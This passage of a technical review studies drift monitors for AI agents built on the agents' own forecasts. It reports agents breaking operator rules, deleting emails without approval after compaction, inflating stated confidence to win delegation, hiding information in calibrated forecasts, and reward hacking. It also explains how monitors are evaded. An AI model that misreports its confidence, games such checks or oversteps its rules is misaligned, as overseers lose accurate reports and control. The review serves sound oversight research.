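Some newer models show the opposite pattern. In experiments by Menon and colleagues, reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that took over from a drifted agent usually identified the correct goal but had trouble acting on it. In another test, several models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held. An agent like this would presumably predict that it will follow its goal, so its failure to do so would show up as prediction error. Unclear instructions explain some of the drift. GPT-5 mini followed its goal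 consistently once the instructions stated that the whole budget, including the stocks it already held, had to serve that goal.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tried to separate planned violations from accidental ones. Their agents handled twelve coding requests in a row under an operator's rule, with comments in the code arguing against it. In one setting, the rule was to save time by relying on an earlier login check, and the comments called for checking again for security. GPT-5 mini broke the rule in none of ten runs at the first request and in all ten by the ninth. A judge model that looked only for explicitly planned violations found almost the same rise. An agent that plans to break a rule should be able to predict that it will.

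In a different setting, without any comments against the rule, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 also broke a rule more often over time. The judge found no explicit plans in those cases, and the researchers suggest that the models may simply have failed to follow the rule. An agent would be less likely to foresee such lapses, so the lapses should produce larger prediction errors. GPT-5 mini's planned violations made the code more secure, so breaking the operator's rule is not always harmful.

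Larger changes may also affect how a model describes itself. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. This narrow training made the models more harmful in general, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Further training on correct answers or secure code partly reversed it. At each stage, the researchers scored the models' answers to 320 provocative prompts and asked the models to rate their own harmfulness, without showing them examples of their behavior. Both scales run from 0 to 1.

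| Stage of training | Measured harm | Self-rated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.07 | near 0 |
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across fifteen versions of the models, measured and self-rated harm had a rank correlation of 0.79. The match was weaker after the corrective trivia training. Self-ratings averaged only 0.14 across the three models, while measured harm fell to 0.18 in the largest but still averaged about 0.56 in the two smaller ones. The two scales are not directly comparable, because the harm score used the worst of ten answers to each prompt. A rise in self-rated harm is still a reason to investigate, but a return to normal is weak evidence that the problem is gone. The training may also have taught the models to describe themselves as harmful without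 insight into their behavior.

Other evidence suggests that agents would miss smaller changes in their own behavior. The best-informed self-predictions that Blandfort and Pawar collected correlated almost as well with other models' behavior (+0.25) as with the model's own (+0.27). The training by Vaugrante and colleagues changed the models far more than ordinary use is likely to, which may explain why their self-ratings moved. If so, gradual drift would be more likely to cause prediction errors than a sudden, drastic change. None of these studies tested that directly.

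An agent can also foresee a failure without intending it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied one model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a small grid to collect a key and open a door. Their main measure compares the model's actions with beliefs and preferences estimated partly from its internal activity, so it does not test stated predictions. But they also asked the model directly about its surroundings, and in three examples it correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then moved that way anyway. If the model had also correctly predicted that the move would fail, a monitor would have recorded zero prediction error.

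The model's stated beliefs also changed much less than its plans. Its preferred move changed 682 times while it reasoned, but at least one of its six answers about the current state switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. So an agent's accurate answers about its situation are not enough to show that it will act on them.

### Rules that drop out of the context

An agent may also break a rule because it no longer has access to the rule. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, the agent's software replaces older text with a summary, which is called *compaction*. These summaries usually keep the goal and the progress so far but often leave out restrictions.

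Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but to wait for the user's approval before deleting any. In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the rule was missing from the summary. In a broader test of several summarizing methods, only 17% of the users' restrictions remained on average.

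Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found the same problem in most of seven models. No model broke the rule while it was in context, but after compaction the violation rate was 30%. In a follow-up on five of the models, the rate was 0% when the summary preserved the rule and 38% when it did not. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports violations in 0% of runs when the summary kept the restrictions and 87% when it omitted them.

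In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations of company rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, by 50 percentage points. It raised violations of general safety norms, such as not exposing private data, by only 6 points, and models often follow those norms without being told. Violations depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke company rules 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53% of the time when it worked from DeepSeek's. An update to the summarizing model could therefore look like goal drift in the agent.

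The loss may not affect task success at all. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes agents rebuilding programs under three rules against cheating, such as not copying the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. Yet the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed when compaction was more frequent, so a chart of forecasts and test results would probably not have shown that rules were being lost. The lost rules do not explain when agents started to cheat, however, because in these runs they started before the first compaction.

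In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped 37% of users' instructions about what to leave alone, but only 6% of their instructions about what to build. An agent can often recover instructions about what to build from its own files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

These studies did not collect forecasts, but the timing and wording of the forecast question would affect what a monitor could detect. Suppose the email agent states a 1% chance of an unapproved deletion at the start of each session, while it still has the rule, and then makes one in 30% of sessions. Counting a deletion as 1, its average error is +0.29. A CUSUM tuned to a rise from 1% to 10%, with a limit of 3.41, would detect this after about seven sessions and give a false alarm roughly every 900 sessions. This works only if a separate program has its own copy of the rule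 and checks each deletion against it.

If the monitor instead asks after compaction how many emails the agent will delete, the agent may answer ten and then delete ten, which gives an error of zero. Asking whether it will delete any without approval may change its behavior, because the question reminds it of the rule. When Wang and colleagues restated the rule after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13.

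The operator can detect a lost rule more directly by checking each new summary against a list of the rules before the agent acts on that summary. The software can also keep the rules outside the summary and add them back after every compaction. In Chen's main tests, this took about 47 tokens, or a few dozen words, and reduced violations to 0%.

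## What monitors have detected in trials with AI agents

No published trial appears to have tested the whole method, with an agent stating its own predictions, a sequential chart tracking the errors, and a later drift in the agent or its setting. Several studies have tested parts of it. Franck and colleagues charted stated probabilities against outcomes, but for an image classifier. Dubey fed prediction errors into a CUSUM while agents worked, but an outside network made the predictions. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) came closest. It tracked the gap between a language model's scores and human ratings through a real change of model, but the model was grading text rather than carrying out tasks.

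### A grader that changed without notice

Many companies have a language model grade their product's answers and treat a fall in the grades as a fall in quality, though grades can also fall because the provider changed the grader. To tell the two apart, Li set aside 200 answers that people had already rated and had the grader re-score one of them at every fifth item. The gap between the grader's score and the human rating works like a prediction error, and Li used an e-process to test whether the average gap had changed. The product's new answers cannot affect this gap, so only a change in the grader can shift its average.

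In Li's experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro a quarter of the way through streams of 1,200 items. The new model graded most criteria slightly more generously, by at most 7 points out of 100. The e-process detected the change in all 60 streams of assistant replies and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. Detection typically took about 500 items, or roughly 100 re-scored answers. With only 50 rated answers, re-scored at every twentieth item, the e-process detected the change in 4 of 60 streams of each kind.

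When nothing changed, the e-process gave a false alarm in 3% of streams. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every re-scored answer, gave one in 75% of the reply streams and 67% of the summary streams. A CUSUM with limits set on unchanged streams gave false alarms in only 8% of reply streams and 3% of summary streams, but it detected the new model in only 8% and 40%, respectively. Few methods outperform a CUSUM tuned to the right size of change, so this weak result may be due to its tuning.

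An operator who uses a judge model to decide whether an agent succeeded could copy this arrangement, using a fixed set of finished tasks that people have graded. The arrangement needs enough re-scoring to work. When Li made the grader much harsher and used the smaller set of rated answers, the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 reply streams and 58 of 60 summary streams. An agent's own forecasts would probably be harder to monitor than these scores, because its tasks change from week to week and pass-or-fail results are noisier than grades.

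### Injected failures and natural ones

Dubey monitored agents as they carried out tasks, in 2,823 runs from 25 datasets. Dubey counts 770 of these runs as live agents with real tools. The agents used small open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, or Gemini 2.5 Flash. In many runs, Dubey injected a failure at a known step, for example by changing the agent's goal or corrupting the content that a tool returned.

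Separate CUSUMs track the outside network's errors in predicting the agent's text, the agent's uncertainty about its words, and the agent's actions. The alarm uses whichever CUSUM is highest, and its threshold is the level that 5% of healthy validation runs exceed. The CUSUMs reset to zero at the start of each run, so they measure change within one task, not a decline from one month to the next.

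On nine datasets of live runs, detection depended heavily on the type of failure.

| Injected failure | Share of failures detected |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself in a loop | 48% to 100% |
| Tool errors that cascade | 17% to 100%, and at least 55% on seven of nine datasets |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66% to 86% on four of the five datasets that included it |
| Tool returns the wrong document | 0% to 20% |
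| Tool returns malformed data | 5% to 50% |

The monitor often missed corrupted content because bad data often leaves the agent's behavior unchanged. Adding nine measurements of the content itself, such as whether a search result is relevant to the query, raised detection of these failures from 27% to 58%. A plausible but wrong number is still undetectable without an outside source to compare it with.

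Failures that were not injected were much harder to detect. Dubey ran 30 tasks with the model's randomness set high, and 11 failed. Seven agents stopped without an answer, three made up a count, and one gave an answer that its sources did not support. The monitors caught one of the three made-up counts. Their AUROC on these natural failures was between 0.31 and 0.42, below chance, so failed runs tended to look more normal than successful ones. Even with a baseline rebuilt from runs with the same randomness, the monitors raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs.

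Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate. A follow-up with 55 runs produced only two invented figures, fewer than the planned minimum of ten, so Dubey drew no conclusion about detection from it.

Injected drift can also make a test too easy. In *Recursive Governance* (2026), the monitor flagged all seven simulated agents that had drifted and none of the ten that had not. But the drifted agents scored 3.3 to 8.3 times the alarm limit, so the test gives little idea of how the monitor would handle drift close to the limit.

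### Fixed checks and a judge model

Simple programs did better than the behavior monitor on tasks with a checkable answer. One of Dubey's programs uses the tool results an agent received to recompute the total it reported. Another checks whether the agent made every tool call the task requires. The table compares these programs with the monitor on the same runs at normal randomness.

| Method | Failures caught | False alarms on healthy runs |
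|---|---|---|
| Recomputed totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recomputed totals and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Behavior monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |

Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so the results overstate how well they work. On 120 new runs, the unchanged checks caught 54% of failures without the second check and 93% with it, again with no false alarms. They also caught all 110 failures of a Llama agent without any adjustment. When an agent returned to its last fact-gathering step and learned which check had failed, it corrected 45% of its failures, compared with 16% when it simply tried again.

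These programs work because someone can list in advance what a correct run must contain, but nobody can write such a list for every way an agent's goal might change. A third check, which tests whether tool results have a valid form, flagged none of the runs with injected goal drift. A judge model that read the runs caught all 21 of its goal-drift cases. It caught only 18% of the cases with corrupted context, while the behavior monitor caught all of them on the same dataset. Across all failures, the judge caught 55%, and it falsely flagged 5% of healthy runs. For abrupt changes of goal, reading the transcript therefore seems more reliable than measuring how surprising each step is, although it requires a model call each time.

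### Short runs leave little time for an alarm

Dubey also tested the monitor on 1,882 runs from AFTraj-2K, a benchmark from another project. Its AUROC was 0.745, but at the 5% false-alarm limit it detected only 4.8% of failures, about as many as flagging 5% of runs at random would.

Both figures can be true because AUROC compares every failed run with every healthy run, while an alarm depends only on whether a run's score reaches a high limit. A failed run that scores higher than 80% of healthy runs raises the AUROC, but it doesn't reach a limit that 95% of healthy runs stay below.

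Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the failure's onset, too soon for the monitor to detect any of them. The monitor detected 51% of the 53 failures that continued for nine steps or more. Those 53 were only 7% of all failures, but they account for about 27 of the roughly 37 detections.

A chart that tracks stated predictions across tasks avoids this problem if the drift lasts, because each new task adds evidence. The problem returns if the operator uses the agent's stated confidence to stop a single run before it fails. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through their tasks stated an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of runs succeeded. Confidence at that point was much worse at identifying failures than confidence at the end, whatever threshold the researchers chose.

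### A guaranteed limit for single runs

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, set the limit for single runs more carefully. They start with a *verifier*, a model that scores each step of a run by how likely the run is to end in a correct answer. From past runs with known results, they estimate how many times more likely a sequence of scores is in a failed run than in a successful one. They use this ratio as the evidence of failure, as in an e-process. They then record the highest ratio reached by each successful run in a separate sample, and use these values to set a limit that few successful runs should cross.

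The researchers tested this on six datasets of mathematics problems and factual questions, with two tool-using agents and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. The next table shows results on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, at a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%.

| Rule | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, limit from a form of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
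| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier score, limit from successful runs | 12% | 36% |

The rule based on Ville's inequality slightly exceeded the permitted rate here and also failed on one of the other datasets. The inequality holds for exact probabilities, but the probabilities here were estimates.

Few operators would accept false alarms on 40% of successful runs, and lowering that rate takes more data. With the researchers' settings, calibrating the monitor to a 5% rate takes at least 116 successful runs, and a 1% rate takes at least 765. With fewer, the monitor never raises an alarm. A few hundred calibration runs were enough in the researchers' tests.

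*E-valuator* tests whether a single run will fail, not whether the agent has changed. Charting the share of runs it flags would give an operator only a weak signal of drift. At the rates in the table, a fall in the agent's success rate from 80% to 70% would raise the share of flagged runs only from 40% to 45%, assuming the verifier scores successful runs and failed runs as it did before.

### Limits that fail on a different agent

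A monitor calibrated on one agent can fail on another. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on a Qwen2.5 agent and applied it to a Llama 3.1 agent with the same tasks and tools, the monitor's AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, and it gave false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the Llama agent's own healthy runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. The baseline must also match the deployment's tools, response times and randomness setting.

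Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, found that a different kind of monitor, which forecasts success or failure from the first part of a coding run, transferred better. Cao tested it on 4,989 runs by ten models on the same 500 tasks, always applying it to models left out of its training. When Cao applied the same predictor to two such models, its calibration errors typically differed by about 2 percentage points for forecasts of success and 4 for forecasts of failure.

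Two larger errors persisted through every check. The predictor overestimated GPT-5 mini's chance of success by about 14 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's chance of failure by about 11. A test on a second benchmark was inconclusive, partly because the predictor never gave a high enough probability of success to forecast one. The predictor may have transferred better than Dubey's monitor because it was trained on the outcomes of several agents, whereas Dubey's monitor was trained on the behavior of one.

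An error of 14 points is larger than the ten-point fall in the running example, so an operator who replaces an agent's model but keeps the old correction could get an immediate false alarm, or miss a real decline if the error has the opposite sign. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) recommends that, until a new baseline is ready, the system decline more tasks, collect fresh calibration runs, or report that its evidence does not cover the current period.

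Stated predictions also need a local baseline, because agents' overconfidence varies so much between models. Correcting them is simpler, since the recalibration curve has only two parameters, while Dubey's monitor needs the normal range of at least 43 measurements. But fitting the curve requires a verified outcome for each baseline task.

### Drift too slow to be surprising

Dubey's monitors detected abrupt changes of goal but missed slow ones. The network predicts each step from the steps before it, so an agent that drifts gradually stays predictable throughout. Only a measure of the whole run's internal consistency detected slow drift, and it did so weakly.

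A moving baseline has the same weakness, as Helm and colleagues found when one of their five simulated agents slowly began to give false answers. To measure how often such an agent escapes detection, they repeated the simulation 100 times each with a fast attack, a slow attack and no attack. They replaced the language model with a simple rule in these runs because running the model hundreds of times would have cost too much. With limits five standard deviations from the moving average, the slow attack was almost indistinguishable from no attack.

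They also proved that, under certain assumptions, attackers can always find a schedule slow enough to evade a chart with a moving baseline. Shifting the group by a given amount takes the same number of false answers no matter how far apart they are, so the attackers can spread them out until every stretch that the chart examines looks normal. The proof covers only shifts up to a certain size and requires enough attacking agents.

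These results come from a simplified setting in which the agents only looked up and exchanged answers, and the attacker did not react to the monitor. The chart could not show which agent was responsible. To summarize the agents' behavior in each round, the researchers used data from all rounds, but a live monitor would not have data from later rounds. They suggest running a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM together, since an attack schedule that evades one may not evade the other.

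A chart of stated predictions with a fixed baseline should detect slow drift better, unless the agent lowers its forecasts as it drifts. No trial has yet shown how often agents do that.

### What a direct trial would require

A direct trial should include several kinds of drift. Xie notes that a deployed system can drift through its model, its tools, the documents it retrieves or user feedback, as well as the requests it receives. Five conditions would cover the main questions.

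| Condition | What the experimenters change | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Nothing | Whether false alarms are as rare as designed |
| Weaker model | Success falls by about ten points | How long detection takes |
| Broken tool | One tool stops working | Whether the agent notices and lowers its forecasts |
| Harder tasks | The share of hard tasks rises from 50% to 80% | Whether forecasts prevent a misleading alarm |
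| Goal drift | Pressure toward another goal builds up | Whether the agent foresees its own drift |

The first four conditions suit coding agents. The trial could use three agents on different current models. Each agent would state its chance of success before its first action, and an independent server would run the tests. The main chart would be a risk-adjusted CUSUM of the prediction errors. The trial should compare it with a CUSUM that ignores the forecasts, one that uses only the baseline success rate for each task type, and an outside monitor like Dubey's. All four monitors need the same average run length, such as 1,000 tasks.

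Much of the data can come from recorded attempts. Each agent would do 1,600 tasks, half of them hard, in each of the first three conditions. That makes 14,400 attempts in total, enough to measure each success rate to within about one percentage point. A program can then draw thousands of random task sequences from the record. The condition with harder tasks needs no new attempts, because the program can draw more of the hard ones. If the agents attempt the same task several times, those attempts are not independent, so the analysis should resample whole tasks, as *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* does.

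A trial needs many sequences because detection delays vary widely. In the running example, the delay averages 87 tasks with a standard deviation of about 55. If good forecasts shortened the average delay by 9%, or about 8 tasks, the trial would need about 740 independent sequences per chart for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Estimating an average run length to within 10% takes about 400 sequences.

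Random sequences remove any effect of one task on the next, such as a false note in the agent's memory, so the trial also needs some live runs. Thirty live sequences, each with 400 baseline tasks and 300 later ones, would take 21,000 attempts. That is too few to measure a 9% improvement, but enough to test the more important benefit of forecasts, which is fewer alarms when tasks get harder. After such a shift, the chart that doesn't use forecasts should raise an alarm in nearly all thirty sequences. If the forecasts fully reflect difficulty, the error chart should raise one in only eight or nine, all by chance.

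Testing for goal drift requires a task in which the agent's actions show its goal. The simulated investment fund is a good candidate, and Menon and colleagues report that the code for the original test is public. Before each quarter, the agent would state the probability that at least 90% of its new investments will serve its assigned goal. A second group should do the same work without being asked for a forecast, because the question might remind the agent of the goal. Restating the rule to the email agent cut its violations from 30% of sessions to 13%. If the forecast question had an equally large effect, the trial would need about 90 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

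Dubey's monitors did poorly on natural failures, so the trial should also follow some agents through ordinary use, with people reading a random sample of transcripts to establish when something changed. Such cases may be rare. If one agent in 500 begins to drift each month, as in the earlier fleet example, a company with 500 agents would record only about twelve cases a year.

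## When the agent has a reason to mislead the monitor

The charts and tests so far rely on each forecast being the agent's honest estimate, even if a poor one. That assumption is less safe once a team uses forecasts to decide which tasks the agent gets, whose work a person checks, or which model to keep. The agent may then do better by reporting a number other than its actual estimate. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) traces this concern back at least to 1950 and Glenn Brier, after whom the Brier score is named.

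### Passing a calibration test without any knowledge

Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a forecaster who knows the true odds will be calibrated in the long run. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the odds can be calibrated too, by using a random device to choose forecasts. These forecasts end up calibrated with probability one on every infinite sequence of successes and failures, provided that the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast and the outcome doesn't depend on the current random draw.

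The randomness is necessary because, for any fixed rule, there is a sequence in which the event happens whenever the forecast is below 50% and doesn't happen otherwise, so the forecasts are always badly wrong.

One rule that works divides the scale into ten bands and has the forecaster always state the midpoint of a band. If the forecaster has never used some band, or that band's success rate so far lies inside it, the forecaster states that band's midpoint. Otherwise, some band with too many successes must sit directly below one with too few. Suppose forecasts of 65% have produced 2 more successes than a 70% rate would give, and forecasts of 75% have produced 4 fewer. The forecaster then states 65% with probability 2/3 and 75% with probability 1/3. If the task succeeds, the excess of 2 grows by 0.3 with probability 2/3, and the shortfall of 4 shrinks by 0.3 with probability 1/3. Weighted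 by 2 and 4, these expected changes cancel, and they also cancel if the task fails. The excesses and shortfalls therefore grow much more slowly than the number of tasks, and every band that the forecaster keeps using ends up calibrated to within its width.

A coding agent could get most of this benefit with a simpler rule. Suppose it sees its test results and always gives its success rate over the last fifty tasks as its forecast. After a fall from 80% to 70%, its forecasts catch up within fifty tasks, and its successes fall short of them by a total of only about 2.5. The CUSUM tuned to this fall raises an alarm only after a shortfall of about six beyond its allowance.

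Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that the problem extends far beyond calibration. Suppose a test uses a finite record of forecasts and outcomes, and passes a forecaster who knows the true odds at least 95% of the time, whatever those odds are. Then an ignorant forecaster can also pass with a probability as close to 95% as desired, whatever the outcomes. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) proves this using a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature chose the odds at random from a list known to the forecaster, the forecaster could pass by stating the resulting average odds. The minimax theorem implies that the order of moves does not matter when both sides can randomize, so the forecaster must have a single random strategy that works whatever odds nature chooses.

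Olszewski and Sandroni extended this result in 2008 to tests with no fixed end, and Eran Shmaya extended it the same year to infinite records. These results depend on several assumptions:

- The tester knows nothing about how the outcomes arise, so the test must pass a correct forecaster under any process.
- The test uses only the forecasts that the forecaster actually made, not those it would have made had events gone differently.
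- The forecaster knows the test and may randomize.

The theorems also show only that a winning strategy exists. They do not say how to construct it, which may be difficult.

A chart of prediction errors satisfies the first two assumptions because it is meant to raise no alarm when the agent forecasts correctly, whether tasks are easy or hard. The separate chart, which compares the success rate with a fixed baseline, violates the first assumption because it raises an alarm when the rate falls, even if the agent predicted the fall. The agent cannot prevent that alarm by changing its forecasts, although it can still influence which tasks it receives.

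### Tests that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing

Olszewski and Sandroni's own solution drops the second assumption. Before any outcomes arrive, the forecaster must submit a complete theory that gives a forecast after every possible history. The tester has a fixed list of outcome sequences and draws a small region around each one. At strictness level *k*, the *i*-th region is small enough that the forecaster's theory gives it a probability of at most 1/2^(*k* + *i*), excluding the listed sequence itself, so the regions together have a probability of at most 1/2^*k*. The test rejects the theory if the actual sequence is not on the list but falls inside one of the regions at every level. A correct theory therefore has zero probability of being rejected, but any random method of choosing theories fails on a large set of sequences.

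"Large" is a topological term here and, as Sandroni and Shmaya note, does not indicate how likely an ignorant forecaster is to be caught. Olszewski and Sandroni also concede that for any finite collection of processes, such a forecaster can make rejection unlikely under all of them. Their test shows what is possible in principle but is unsuitable for running on an agent's log.

Prior knowledge can also help the tester. If everyone knows that the success rate is constant, the tester can require a single forecast for all periods and check it against the long-run frequency, which an ignorant forecaster could match only by luck. Sandroni and Shmaya studied a weaker assumption, that every order of the outcomes is equally likely. They constructed a test for infinite data that uses only the forecasts made and that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing. No such test exists for any finite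 amount of data.

Another approach is to use contracts, which *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) analyzes. The paper defines an expert as someone who can find things out, rather than someone who already knows the odds. The forecaster receives a payment, names the outcome it considers least likely, and pays a penalty if that outcome occurs. In one example, one of two outcomes has a 75% chance, but nobody knows which. An expert who starts with no view can run a pilot study that correctly identifies the likelier outcome 75% of the time. Naming the other outcome then lowers the expert's risk of the penalty from 1/2 to 3/8.

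Suppose the penalty is 80, the study costs 5 and the payment is 38. The expert faces an expected penalty of 30 and so expects to gain 38 − 30 − 5 = 3, while a charlatan with no view expects to lose 2 and should refuse. But a charlatan who already leans toward one outcome may accept, and Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can make every charlatan refuse and every expert accept. If the expert cannot learn, no contract separates the two. The method also assumes that the forecaster cares about the payments, which is uncertain for an AI agent.

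The most practical response is to add a second forecaster. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) studies tests that compare two forecasters on the same outcomes and either pick the better informed one or remain undecided. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) compared how much probability each forecaster had given to what happened. By Ville's inequality, if one forecaster gives the true odds, the other has at most a 5% chance of ever leading by a factor of 20, whatever it forecasts. Feinberg and Stewart (2008) checked whether each forecaster is calibrated within groups formed by the other's forecasts. Comparison helps only if at least one of the two has useful information.

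### Calibrated forecasts that leave information out

An agent that does know its odds can also pass a calibration test while hiding part of what it knows. Suppose a coding agent has a 90% chance of success on half of its tasks and a 50% chance on the other half, and can tell them apart. If it states 70% on every task, it is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of its tasks succeed. But its expected Brier score is 0.21, worse than the 0.17 it would get by stating the true odds. The table also includes an agent that states 90% or 50% at random.

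| Forecasts | Average error | Success rate at each stated level | Standard deviation of forecasts | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 90% and 50% | 0 | 90% and 50% | 20 points | 0.17 |
| 70% on every task | 0 | 70% | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% and 50% at random | 0 | 70% at both levels | 20 points | 0.25 |

The average error is zero in every row, so a chart that only sums the signed errors misses both kinds of misreporting. A chart of Brier scores can also miss misreporting if it takes its expected score from the agent's own forecasts. A forecast of *p* implies an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 for a stated 70%, so the chart would show no excess. Measured against the baseline score of 0.17, the excess is 0.04 per task, and a chart set to average 1,000 tasks between false alarms would take roughly 110 tasks to raise an alarm.

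But the baseline chart can't distinguish an agent that hides information from one that is given harder work. If an honest agent's share of hard tasks rises from 50% to 80%, its expected score becomes 0.218, slightly worse than if it always stated 70%. A reference forecaster that recognizes the two kinds of task can separate these cases. The monitor adds the agent's error on tasks that the reference rates as easy and subtracts it on the rest. The result averages zero for an honest agent, even when the mix of tasks changes, and +0.20 for an agent that always states 70%. A CUSUM of these values would detect the switch to a constant 70% in about 30 tasks. If the reference recognized the kind of task only three times in four, detection would take about 80 tasks, which is still faster than the baseline chart.

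The monitor can get an even earlier warning from the forecasts themselves, before any outcomes arrive. By the earlier split of the Brier score, the honest forecasts here score 0.21 − 0.04 = 0.17, where 0.21 is the variance of the outcomes and 0.04 is the variance of the forecasts. An agent that withholds information but stays calibrated scores worse, so its forecasts must vary less. The agent could restore the variation by stating 90% and 50% at random, but its forecasts would then be miscalibrated at each level, which the calibration CUSUM described earlier can detect.

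In the model in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026), an expert who knows the true odds makes forecasts for a decision-maker who knows nothing about the process. The decision-maker follows the forecasts as long as they pass a calibration test, whose tolerance shrinks over time, and otherwise imposes a heavy penalty. In the long run, the expert can pass with any pattern of forecasts made by grouping honest forecasts and reporting each group's average, and with no other pattern.

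They illustrate this with ten days of weather in which each day has an 80% chance of being like the day before. Honest forecasts give an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. A vaguer series of 60% and 40% also passes the test, since rain falls on three of the five days given 60% and two of the five given 40%. A series exaggerated to 100% and 0% fails.

Vague forecasts can pay off for the agent. Suppose the team lets the coding agent work alone whenever its forecast is at least 75%. Honest forecasts would win it half the tasks. But it could merge all the 90% tasks with three fifths of the 50% tasks and state 75% for the whole group, which would be true on average:

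(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.75.

The agent would then get 80% of the tasks and stay perfectly calibrated. If delegation breaks even at 75%, the team gains nothing from these tasks. With honest forecasts, the team would gain 15 points above break-even on half of them.

Jain and Perchet prove that the damage is limited. In the long run, someone who follows calibrated forecasts does at least as well as they would by repeating the best single action. In this example, that action is never to delegate, so the team is no worse off than without the agent. Ignoring calibration and learning from past payoffs is not necessarily safer, because the expert can do at least as well against a common class of such learning methods as against the calibration test, and sometimes better.

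### An agent paid for being chosen

Jain and Perchet assume that everyone sees the outcome of every forecast. In the Confidence Game, which Arghal and colleagues published in October 2026, the user sees an outcome only if she delegates the task. She can do a task herself, which always works but takes effort, or pay the agent a smaller fee, which it keeps even if it fails. The agent privately learns whether its chance of success is high or low, then reports either high or low. The user does not know how able the agent is or whether it is honest or strategic, and she updates her beliefs after each task.

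The researchers prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium of the two-period game. If the user believed every report, she would attribute a failure after a report of high confidence to bad luck, since even an honest agent sometimes fails. A strategic agent would therefore falsely claim high confidence, because it would earn the fee without damaging its reputation for honesty.

How much the agent inflates its stated confidence depends on its reputation. If the user would keep trusting the agent after a failure, it claims high confidence on every task. If one failure could make the user stop trusting it and it values future fees enough, it inflates only some of the time. In this case, more trust leads to more inflation, because a trusting user blames more of its failures on bad luck. An agent may also understate its chances of success, but only if the user thinks it is more likely to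 be strategic than honest.

In the experiment described earlier, a language model that knew its true chance of success took the agent's place in 100 situations, one for each combination of 25 sets of user beliefs and four weights on the current fee. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably complete. If the two kinds of task were equally common, about 36% of its confident claims would be false.

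The model inflated its reported confidence less than the theory predicts. When the only equilibrium was to claim high confidence every time, it did so on 72% of the hard tasks. It predicted that the user would accept a confident report 68% of the time, although she would always have accepted, and it overestimated how much a failure would damage its reputation. A model with more accurate predictions might therefore inflate its confidence more.

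In a second experiment, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated its chances of being right. When asked directly, it stated an average confidence of 82% and answered 73% correctly. The game doubled this overconfidence from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points and reduced the gap between the model's average confidence on right and wrong answers from 28.5 points to 13.9. When the model stated a confidence of 90% or more, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it.

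Consistently inflated forecasts don't mislead a drift monitor, because the baseline correction removes constant overconfidence, whether it is deliberate or honest. But if a team starts assigning tasks by forecast halfway through the year, the agent may gain a reason to inflate its forecasts further. An extra ten points of overconfidence would look much like a fall in the success rate from 80% to 70%. The success-rate chart would show no decline among comparable tasks, which would suggest that the forecasts were the cause.

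No correction can restore the lost discrimination. Over the two-period game, a user who trusted the model's reports in the first experiment would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. The researchers calculate that 71% of this loss would remain even if she knew exactly how the agent distorted its reports.

### A penalty that changed the writing more than the conduct

Training an agent not to make misleading statements can make a monitor less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run that was not part of any production model. In that run, a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended, had accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

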